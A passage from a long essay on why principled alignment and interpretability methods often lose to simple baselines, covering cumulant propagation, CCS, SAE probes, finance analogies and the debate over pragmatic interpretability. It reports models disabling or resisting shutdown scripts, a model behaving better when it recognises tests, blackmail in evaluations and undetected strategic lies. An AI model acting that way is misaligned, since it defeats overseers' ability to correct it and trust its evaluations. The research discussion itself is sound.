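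In deeper networks, the values that reach later layers are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The centre's method, cumulant propagation, therefore summarises their distribution with cumulants and passes these from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The researcher chooses the highest order to track, $K$. A larger $K$ is more accurate on wide networks but takes much more computation.

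The Alignment Research Center had published the basic idea in 2022, but a straightforward version doesn't match sampling. The covariance between two different neurons is typically small in a wide network, so approximating it does little harm. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with width, and neither does the error from approximating it. Wu and colleagues therefore handle such terms more precisely, and for odd $K$ they also track one extra number from the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width. The centre's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the discovery of these details to the decision to compete with sampling, which is a good argument for setting a simple baseline early, even if one is willing to be patient with theory.

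The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, independent random weights and polynomial activation functions. To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ at width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. This advantage applies as the width grows, and only if the target error is at most on the order of $1/n^2$.

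In experiments at a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to lose to sampling at $K = 4$. Cleverly spaced samples, a stronger baseline, improved on random sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues compared it with 5,695 random samples, which took about as much computation. That many samples are useless for estimating probabilities well below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it still beat every baseline down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

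These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code. It was also slightly less efficient than ordinary training when Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another. Its most important limitation is that it relies on random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the method can't identify which ones to track. The centre hopes to solve this by updating an explanation at each step of training, but hasn't yet shown how. Wu and Hilton's transformers were trained, so the 2026 result doesn't reverse the ranking they found.

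### An open contest at greater depth

The Alignment Research Center then invited others to improve on its method. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper, but said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Contestants could use any method within a fixed amount of computation.

Sampling did better in Phase 1, which used networks with 32 layers and a width of 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which a contestant compiled with a language model's help, reports that the advantage of third-order cumulant propagation fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. An update, jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), describes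 an improved mechanistic estimator that cut the third-order method's error by 77% but still had about eight times the error of a sampling method that used 66,048 evenly spread input directions.

Mechanistic calculations were still useful as an aid to sampling. One team calculated the averages at the ninth layer analytically and compared them with the averages in its samples. Using the difference to correct its estimate for the last layer reduced the error by 17.6%.

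For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers and a width of 1,024, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power $K$. That ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks on which the method had already won. A win for this mechanistic method in Phase 2 would therefore be evidence that it works on larger networks, but it wouldn't overturn the Phase 1 result.

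Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, describes reaching about tenth place on the public leaderboard with third-order cumulant propagation, using about a quarter of the allowed computation. Another entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), weights an analytic estimate at 75% and a sampled one at 25%. The prizes depend on a final run on unseen networks, not on the public leaderboard. Without a published result from that run, it remains unclear whether mechanistic estimation or sampling does better on deeper networks, even those with random weights.

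## Why simple baselines win when they do

In the best-documented cases, near-ties and large losses tend to have different causes. In most near-ties, the principled method and the baseline have much in common. In most large losses, the principled method's training objective rewards something other than the task researchers used to compare the two.

| Principled method | Baseline | Gap | Kind of loss | Best explanation |
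|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Top principal component | 71.2% against 69.2% | Works for another reason | Both use contrast pairs, and the baseline favours consistency too |
| Internal coherence maximization (ICM) | Bootstrapped prompts with contradictions removed | Baseline closes 83–100% of the gap to correct labels | Ties at higher cost | Both reuse the model's own predictions, on easy benchmarks |
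| Logistic regression, used for steering | Difference in means | Effect of 0.13 against 0.77 on one model, 0.55 against 0.58 on a larger one | Scores lower | Its loss measures detection |
| Probes on SAE latents | Ordinary probes | Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average over 113 datasets | Scores lower | The SAE's loss measures reconstruction |
| Steering with SAE latents | Prompting | 0.17 against 1.07, out of 2 | Scores lower | The SAE's loss ignores effects on the output |
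| Multi-agent debate | Majority vote | 73.8% against 76.9% | Scores lower at higher cost | Debate ends in a vote, which supplies most of the gain |
| Internal auditing tools | Questioning with a helper model | No internal tool matched the three best questioning tools (51.6–58.0% success) | Scores lower | Planted secrets may be easy to draw out |
| Integrated gradients | Random ranking of pixels | No better | Ties at higher cost | The test partly measures how a method spreads its pixels |

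### Both methods share the step that matters

Two methods will score about the same if they share the step that accounts for most of their performance. Emmons made this argument about CCS in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance*, and compared contrast pairs to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. They took the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", did the same for nine similar pairs, and ran principal component analysis on the ten differences. One component explained most of the variation. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and Emmons worries that the paper shows only its best examples. But the baseline that nearly tied with CCS uses essentially this method, which needs no theory of truth.

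Emmons also suggested that the two-point gap remains because CCS learns a constant as well as a direction, while the baseline always uses a threshold of zero. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because CCS answers a question by comparing the scores of the two texts in a pair, and the constant shifts both scores equally, so it never changes which is higher. The constant could affect the answers only by changing the direction that training finds.

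The evidence is clearest for debate, because researchers can test the vote on its own. Choi and colleagues varied the number of debating agents from one to five and found that accuracy generally rose with the number, as expected if the benefit comes from collecting more answers. They also proved that if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, a vote among enough independent agents will almost certainly be right, even if each agent is right less than half the time.

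A shared step can't explain why prompting beat SAE steering, since those methods have almost nothing in common except the model.

### The baseline contains the principle

Some baselines apply the principle behind the objective, although nobody designed them to. For example, principal component analysis on contrast pairs favours consistent directions, and bootstrapping tends to make labels more coherent.

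Shrivastava and colleagues found another overlap when they built a linear probe on ICM's idea that a model should be able to predict each label from the others. On a few ordinary datasets, this probe did about as well as CCS and often came close to a probe trained on correct labels. In hindsight, they didn't find this very surprising. For a linear probe, mutual predictability amounts to pushing the two groups of examples far apart, which the confidence term in CCS also does. The two probes therefore use nearly the same calculation, although CCS came from an argument about logic and the other from an argument about coherence.

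If a baseline already applies the same principle as the principled method, data that mislead one should mislead the other. On film reviews, adding the word "Banana" misled both CCS and principal components. But CCS still worked on some datasets where principal components failed, so the two methods overlap only partly.

### The principled method has more to estimate

A method that is optimal in theory can still lose to a simple baseline because it has to estimate many numbers from few examples. Psychologists and economists studied this problem long before language models existed.

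*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares two ways of predicting an outcome from several measurements. Multiple regression, the principled method, finds the weights that best fit past cases. The simple method puts all the measurements on the same scale, gives them equal weight and adds them up. A person decides only which measurements to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, with regression tested on cases that were not used to fit its weights.

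| Outcome | Data | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes lists the result for grades twice because two groups of judges had tried to predict the same students' grades. If we count that result once, equal weights win two out of three comparisons instead of three out of four.

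Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per measurement before it beats equal weights. The psychiatric data had 78 cases per measurement and the grades data had nine, and both results fit the rule. The faculty ratings are borderline, because Dawes fitted the weights on half the students, or about 18 per measurement. Equal weights still won clearly there.

Equal weights do well partly because moderate errors in the weights make little difference. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.8, even though each gives double weight to a different variable. Dawes and Corrigan also tried random weights with the correct signs. These predicted the faculty ratings with an average correlation of 0.39, about the same as regression and twice the admissions committee's 0.19.

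Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to measure and bad at combining the measurements. Burns and colleagues' work with contrast pairs fits this description well. They chose an informative comparison, and several ways of combining the numbers then worked about equally well.

### When fitting starts to pay

A small calculation shows how much data a fitted method needs. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of ten uncorrelated measurements, each with a variance of 1, plus noise that also has a variance of 1. Five of the true weights are 0.3 and five are 0.1. We measure a method's error as the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the true ones.

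With $n$ examples, regression estimates each of the ten weights with a variance of $1/n$, so its expected error is $10/n$. The equal-weight method estimates only the average weight, 0.2, which adds an error of $1/n$. But each of its weights is wrong by 0.1, which adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 however much data there is. Statisticians call the permanent error "bias" and the error that shrinks with more data "variance".

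| Examples | Regression | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| 90 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 360 | 0.028 | 0.103 |

Regression overtakes at 90 examples. In general, with $p$ measurements, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and true weights $w_i$ that average $\bar{w}$, it overtakes at

$$n^* = \frac{(p-1)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_i (w_i - \bar{w})^2}$$

Regression needs more examples to beat the simple method when there are more weights to estimate, and many more when the true weights are closer together, because the simple method is then already nearly right. If the true weights were 0.22 and 0.18 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, regression would need 2,250 examples.

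### Equal shares of a portfolio

Investing is a harsher test of the same idea. If an investor knows the expected returns $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a set of assets, the best portfolio holds the assets in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This is the formula for the best classifier's direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, with the expected returns $\mu$ in place of the difference in means $\delta$.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 versions of this method with the 1/N rule, which divides the money equally among $N$ assets. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N across seven datasets. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), describes the procedure. Each month, they estimated the returns and covariances from the previous 60 or 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the next month. They then calculated the Sharpe ratio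 of these returns, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

On one dataset of US stock market sectors, the basic optimised portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on the data used to choose it. On new months, its ratio was 0.08, while 1/N had 0.19.

The formula fails so badly because it magnifies small errors. Suppose two assets both return 8% a year on average, with the same volatility and a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. But if the investor estimates the first return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into the first asset and bets 535% against the second.

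DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out when the optimised portfolio should win. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns from $M$ months of data, 1/N does better on average when

$$S_*^2 - S_{1/N}^2 < \frac{N}{M}$$

Here $S_*$ is the best possible Sharpe ratio and $S_{1/N}$ is the ratio for equal shares. As in the regression example, the threshold depends on how many numbers the method must estimate and how much performance the simple rule loses. If the two ratios are 0.15 and 0.12, values chosen to resemble the US market, their squares differ by 0.0081. For 25 assets, the optimised portfolio needs 25 / 0.0081, or about 3,090 months of data, more than 250 years.

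*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) helps explain why the 1/N rule, which gives every asset an equal share, comes so close to the best portfolio. Yuan and Zhou prove that 1/N becomes optimal as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives the returns and the remaining risks average out. The rule is therefore another baseline with a principled justification, since it is optimal in a simple kind of market. They also found that combining 1/N with an estimated portfolio beat 1/N alone when there were few assets relative to the months of data, but not when there were many.

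### How much estimation explains in alignment

Limited data explains few of the alignment cases. For example, CCS and principal component analysis each estimate one direction with the same number of weights, so a difference in how much they have to estimate can't explain why they perform almost equally well.

A probe on 16 SAE latents has far fewer weights to fit than one on a whole activation, so by this argument it should do best when examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues expected some such advantage but found no meaningful gain, even with very few examples. One reason may be that an SAE probe also has to use those few examples to choose its 16 latents from a dictionary of 16,000 to a million. Training for the ordinary probes also penalised large weights, which gave them some protection against overfitting.

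Logistic regression generally finds a different direction from the difference in means, even with unlimited data, so estimation error doesn't explain why difference in means steers better.

The best example of a crossover in these cases is in the ICM follow-up, where correct labels clearly outperformed the simple unsupervised methods once the training set was large, though this result compares using labels with using none rather than ICM with its baselines.

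### The training loss measures something else

The largest losses fit a different explanation, which is that an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, not to detect harmful requests or steer a model's output. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that measures like reconstruction error are easy to optimise but don't necessarily track understanding, so they wanted a practical task that was hard to fake. They trained the linear probe in their comparison directly on that task.

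One test of this explanation is whether a method's performance on the task improves as its score on its own objective does, and often it doesn't. SAEs can explain most of the variance in artificial data without recovering the true features. Natural language autoencoders and coherence searches can both get worse at the task while their scores on their own objectives improve.

Whether a method's objective matches the task can depend on how researchers use the method. Logistic regression is trained for detection and does it well, but it loses to simple baselines when researchers reuse its direction for steering.

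Prompting has an advantage on steering benchmarks because chat models are trained to follow instructions, which is very close to what those benchmarks score. In that sense, prompting takes a lot of work, but the model's developers have already done most of it.

This explanation doesn't help with CCS or ICM. Their losses don't measure truth directly, but neither do the baselines that tied with them.

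### The baseline uses labels

Access to labels explains only some of the simple baselines' wins. Baselines such as principal components, bootstrapping and majority vote don't train on correct answers, and SAE probes lost to baseline probes trained on the same labels.

The explanation that simple baselines win because they use labels fits *AxBench* best. There, difference in means learned from labelled responses, while the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used no labels. But using the same labels to choose SAE latents didn't improve steering.

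Methods meant to work without labels can also depend on them indirectly. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the original CCS experiments all used training sets balanced between the possible correct answers, and shows that imbalance makes CCS less reliable. Balancing a dataset this way requires knowing the answers. Canavan and colleagues read activations from the layer where CCS performed best on ordinary maths problems, and choosing that layer also requires correct answers.

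Dawes recommended equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome. A university can't wait 20 years to see how its doctoral students' careers turn out, but it can add up test scores, grades and references because it knows each should count in an applicant's favour. A researcher with an unlabelled direction in activation space doesn't have this knowledge, because either end could mean "true".

### The benchmark is too easy

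Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that coming close to the results of a few thousand correct labels is "not a very high bar" on datasets like GSM8K and Alpaca. If several methods can clear it, a tie between them doesn't show they are equally good.

Harder tests should then reveal differences, but the evidence so far is mixed. CCS outperformed principal components when researchers read activations at the full stop after the answer. No method, simple or principled, did well reliably in Canavan and colleagues' stress tests, and a test can also be too hard to separate two methods.

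Some benchmarks favour the baseline because they are easy. Importance sampling and questioning both won on models whose rare inputs or planted secrets were probably easy to find. The methods they beat, activation extrapolation and internal tools, were meant for cases where a search or a conversation would find nothing.

### Which results get written up

These eight cases can't show how often principled methods lose, because anyone who looks for surprising defeats will find some. A paper in which a new method loses to a difference of two averages is more memorable than one in which it wins as expected.

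Selective reporting can also hide failures. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task, and relatively few in which they had helped. Szablewski and colleagues tried SAEs on their models with planted quirks but left them out of the main results because the output on unrelated prompts was too noisy to contain much useful signal. They report this in an appendix, where someone counting wins and losses could easily miss it.

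Results also depend on how much effort researchers put into each side of the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues tried five baseline methods with ten settings each, but used only logistic regression on SAE latents. They also chose the layer where the baselines did best. But they used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which should have favoured the SAEs. It is hard to say whether these choices helped the baselines or the SAEs more.

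Weak baselines can make a principled method look better than it is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that some positive results for SAE classifiers came from comparisons with probes that read only the last token. But it warns against assuming that this explains every disagreement between papers, which also differ in their models, data, classifiers and ways of choosing latents.

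Retelling a result adds another layer of selection. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's popular version of the finance result, in which an investor with 50 funds would need about 500 years of data to beat equal shares, and finds the academic record messier. The 500 years match the 6,000 months that DeMiguel and colleagues calculated for 50 assets in a market where equal shares are nearly optimal. In another of their scenarios, where the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and equal shares have 0.20, an investor with 50 assets would need about 600 months, or 50 years.

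Finance researchers have rechecked whether optimised portfolios beat equal shares. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, replicated the comparison and still found equal shares (1/N) hard to beat. Li, in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, argues that results from a few datasets are open to selection bias, and instead uses many datasets to test 13 optimised rules that researchers had claimed were better than 1/N. In alignment research, the closest equivalent is the test of SAE probes on 113 datasets. The original comparison of CCS with principal components used ten, and the comparison of ICM with simple prompting used four.

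## How much a conceptual argument should count against a benchmark result

When a method loses to a simple baseline, researchers have to decide how much less to trust the argument behind it. Some see no reason to trust a method on tasks people can't check if it can't beat the baseline on tasks they can. Others think today's tasks are a poor guide to future AI systems, so a good argument can outweigh a few bad scores. Interpretability researchers debated this publicly in December 2025, after Google DeepMind's team announced a change in how it chooses its work.

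### The case for proxy tasks

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues drop their old goal of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now start from an ability that would help make very advanced AI safe, such as finding a model's hidden goals, and look for a task on current models that tracks it, such as an auditing game. They consider a proxy task good if success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the larger goal.

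They also try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes, steering and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They develop something new only if these fail, though they don't object to a complicated method that verifiably works.

Their main evidence is their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In early 2024, they measured progress by how accurately an SAE with few active latents could reconstruct a model's activations. Reconstruction improved, but they couldn't say how low the error had to be or what an SAE that accurate could be used for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the post, Nanda admits he learned little in those months. The team learned much more by testing whether probes on SAE latents generalise better than ordinary probes, and found that they mostly don't.

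Researchers investigated a second example without any internal tools. While solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. However, Palisade, another group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The simple explanation was apparently right for Gemini but didn't hold for every model.

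### Steering a model that knows it is being tested

Google DeepMind's favourite example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's alignment before its 2025 release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The researchers then subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction was the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts.

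Nanda and colleagues point out that SAEs didn't beat this direction, although they would have expected SAEs to help with such an abstract concept. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, SAEs still helped to show that awareness was growing, because latents related to evaluations became more active during training. Anthropic also used some of these latents for steering, along with contrasting prompts. This fits the earlier evidence that SAEs are better for discovering a problem than for acting on a known concept.

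The 8% is harder to interpret. The direction might contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the misaligned actions instead of uncovering them. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility but doubts it. The post also reports that many other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Those directions may only have stopped it from talking about the test, while the successful one changed what it believed. The successful one may also have done something else. Reassuringly, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that even with its awareness suppressed, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

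Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real, so there is no known rate to compare with the 8%. The best-known success of the pragmatic approach therefore depends partly on an argument about what the steering did.

Later work on other models doesn't settle the matter. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They calculated a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt addressed to a real user and one to an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary chat with an AUROC above 0.7. Some of that separation may reflect differences in topic and style, since the benchmark questions and chat prompts came from different datasets.

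The direction barely predicted which responses would show awareness of a test. Steering towards evaluation made several models express more awareness, but Anthropic needed the opposite effect. That effect was hard to test on these models because a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's ordinary responses.

### The case for understanding why a method works

Four days after Google DeepMind's post, Leo Gao defended the ambitious goal of understanding networks fully. Gao compared simple experiments on a model to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each result rules out a few possibilities, and a programmer can hold a mistaken belief for a long time before a result exposes it. A proper debugger shows everything at once. Full understanding would similarly help researchers choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, as the two explanations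 of the 8% do.

Gao's more important argument is about future systems, which will probably be very different from current ones. Researchers who know why a method works can tell which changes would break it. Without that knowledge, they may get no warning before it fails, as can already happen with unsupervised methods when there are no correct labels to check against.

Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. One measure replaces a network's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, and checks whether the network still performs well. Another disables everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

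There has been a lot of progress by these weaker measures. A 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models trained specially to be easy to interpret.

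One commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and any part left out could change the answer. If the aim is only a good approximate explanation, it isn't clear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.

Gao's measures are harder to satisfy by accident than reconstruction error, because they test whether an explanation accounts for what the network does. But a high score still doesn't show that the explanation would help anyone catch a deceptive model. For that reason, Google DeepMind would judge ambitious methods by their results on practical tasks.

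In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford researcher Potts (2025) asks what he would do if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks. In the near term, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects such tests to break down as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. He admits he can't yet point to a clear case of interpretability making AI safer.

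### Should researchers plan for impact?

Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, objected to the planning more than to the simple methods. He argued that researchers who must explain in advance how a project will improve AI safety, preferably within ten years, will avoid the open-ended work that leads to deep discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed those theories.

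David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a similar case with a story about glass in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano had already put their craft to practical use in spectacles. Galileo then used Murano lenses to build a telescope that could show distant ships, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary. He had no practical reason to point the telescope at the sky, but he did, and he found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had long cared about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text.

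These examples come from people whose curiosity led to great discoveries. They show that unplanned research can succeed, but not how often it does, or whether the same people would have found less with more frequent checks.

Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that most progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks incremental work could succeed in alignment should generally favour it. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, adds that safety researchers face time pressure that Newton did not.

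Google DeepMind's researchers also see a place for curiosity. They recommend exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of what they have found. They admit that this could make them miss some breakthroughs. They disagree about how much basic science the field needs, but they think it already does more than the value of that work justifies, because researchers enjoy it.

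Some of the best evidence for Ngo's view comes from that same post. The Sonnet 4.5 work, by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The team finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not for finding one. In another project, its researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction that represents the model's assistant persona. Nanda and colleagues accept that starting with a proxy task might not have worked. They think Lindsey's team can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

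### Judging a method by how it could fail

Paul Christiano's approach gives current results less weight than any of these. In *My research methodology* (2021), he rejects a training method if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces a model that deceives people and resists correction, or in which the method costs too much to compete with unsafe ones. He and his colleagues later applied this builder-and-breaker approach to the diamond-in-the-vault problem.

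One of his examples is a method that looks for a description of the world that people can understand and that predicts the data. In his first failure story, the AI instead learns to simulate individual atoms and takes its predictions from the simulation. A description that matches those predictions must include all the atoms. Adding facts about how atoms make up people or computers makes it longer without improving its predictions, so the search doesn't favor descriptions that include the facts people need.

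Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. He revised the story so that the AI uses concepts that are simpler than atoms but still unfamiliar to people. This version didn't have the same flaw, so he went back to changing the method.

Conceptual arguments are attractive mainly because they are fast. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. A method that holds up against a wide range of stories about how it could fail also has a better chance of working on AI systems that don't exist yet. Christiano put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50%. He wanted experiments to continue in parallel, because he thought it about as likely that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter.

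How much a conceptual argument should count depends on which failure stories are considered plausible. When Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a story is convincing enough to abandon a method, Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't. Nearly every method fails this test. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fails it because Farquhar and colleagues proved that any feature can have zero CCS loss. A linear probe trained on human labels fails it too, because the probe may be a human simulator, which predicts what a human would say rather than what is true. Worst-case reasoning therefore helps a principled objective that has lost to a baseline only if the objective survives a failure story that the baseline doesn't.

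### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Proxy tasks are themselves vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A Google DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every strategic lie. The post recommends looking regularly for ways a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal.

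Amer supports the pragmatic approach but considers this remedy too weak, because it gives researchers no way to tell that a proxy has stopped working before they spend months on it. Evaluation awareness is a case where researchers did notice. Anthropic didn't report full results from some tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes. Its explanation, which Simon Willison quotes, was that Haiku often said it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

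In both cases, the models mentioned the test, which showed that they had recognised it. A model that recognised the test without mentioning it would have produced the same good scores without this warning.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh writes that interpretability can succeed by improving understanding or by improving performance on a task, and worries that researchers who have to beat simple baselines to continue will keep the methods that score well and drop those that teach them something. Methods that read a model's internals also require more resources than methods that don't, so they start at a disadvantage.

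This is a real risk for work meant to explain, but it is a weaker defence when researchers have promised a better detector, as they did with SAE probes. A proxy task can also test understanding directly. For example, researchers can predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively, then try it.

### Does success carry over to what nobody can check?

Both sides want methods that work on future models and accept that understanding and testing are useful. They disagree mainly about whether success on tasks researchers can check today predicts success on tasks they can't check.

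Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, so a method that works now has a reasonable chance of working on those systems. Gao expects larger differences and trusts explanations to hold up better than benchmark scores. Ngo and Shah disagree instead about how much it matters to know beforehand that a technique will work. Shah thinks techniques such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can know beforehand that they will. Ngo prefers scientific work partly because, if it succeeds, people will know in advance.

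The choice between a baseline and a principled method depends on how likely each is to keep its accuracy on questions nobody can check. Suppose that on yes-no questions people can check, the baseline is right 95% of the time and the principled method 80%. On questions nobody can check, each either keeps its accuracy or drops to guessing, at 50%. If the principled method has a 60% chance of keeping its accuracy, its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If the baseline has a 50% chance, its expected accuracy is 72.5%, and it is still the better choice. If the baseline has only a 30% chance, its expected accuracy falls to 63.5%, and the principled method is better.

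A principled method can deserve more trust than a baseline that beats it, but only if there is good reason, such as a sound argument, to think it much more likely to work beyond the benchmark. The argument for CCS is a weak reason, because CCS tracked the word "Banana" on film reviews just as its baseline did.

Researchers can partly test for this by giving a current model a property they expect future models to have. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post used the example of prefill attacks, in which an auditor writes the beginning of a model's answer and lets the model continue. These attacks work well on today's models, but smarter models will probably recognise them. The commenter suggested training a model to know about prefill attacks, then comparing how well the attacks and tools that examine the model's internals work on it. Nanda preferred to study problems that occur naturally but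 agreed that artificial ones can test a narrow prediction.

### How much one loss should change your mind

Bayes' rule can show how much a loss should count. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a researcher gives a new method a 50% chance of being useful, meaning that it would work in the situations it was designed for. It then loses to a simple baseline on an easy benchmark. Even a useful method often loses there, because the baseline already does well. Say that a useful method would lose 70% of the time and a useless one 90%. The chance that the method is useful falls only slightly:

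$$P(\text{useful} \mid \text{loss}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.35}{0.80} \approx 44\%$$

Now suppose that it loses on a test that its own theory said it would win. A useful method would lose this test only 20% of the time, while a useless one would still lose 90% of the time:

$$P(\text{useful} \mid \text{loss}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.10}{0.55} \approx 18\%$$

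It would take six independent losses on easy benchmarks to have the same effect. Benchmarks are rarely independent, so even many losses may count for less than the result of one well-chosen test.

By this reasoning, the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data should count heavily, because that is where researchers hoped the probes would do better. SAE steering's loss to prompting should count for less, because the argument for SAEs doesn't imply that they would beat a written instruction at making a chat model mention a chosen topic, such as a bridge.

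The conceptual argument affects the calculation in two ways. It helps set the starting probability, so a researcher who began at 80% because of a very strong argument would still be at 47% after the method lost the second test. It also determines how surprising the loss is, which makes it easy to protect a theory. If its defender decides after seeing the result that current versions are immature and a useful method would have lost 60% of the time, the probability falls only from 50% to 40%.

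Interpreting a win takes the same care. With the first set of numbers, winning the easy benchmark would raise the probability that the method is useful from 50% to 75%, because a useful method would win 30% of the time and a useless one only 10%. But if the researchers tuned their own method carefully and neglected the baseline, a useless method might also win 30% of the time, and a win would leave the probability at 50%.

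### Reporting results that can count against a theory

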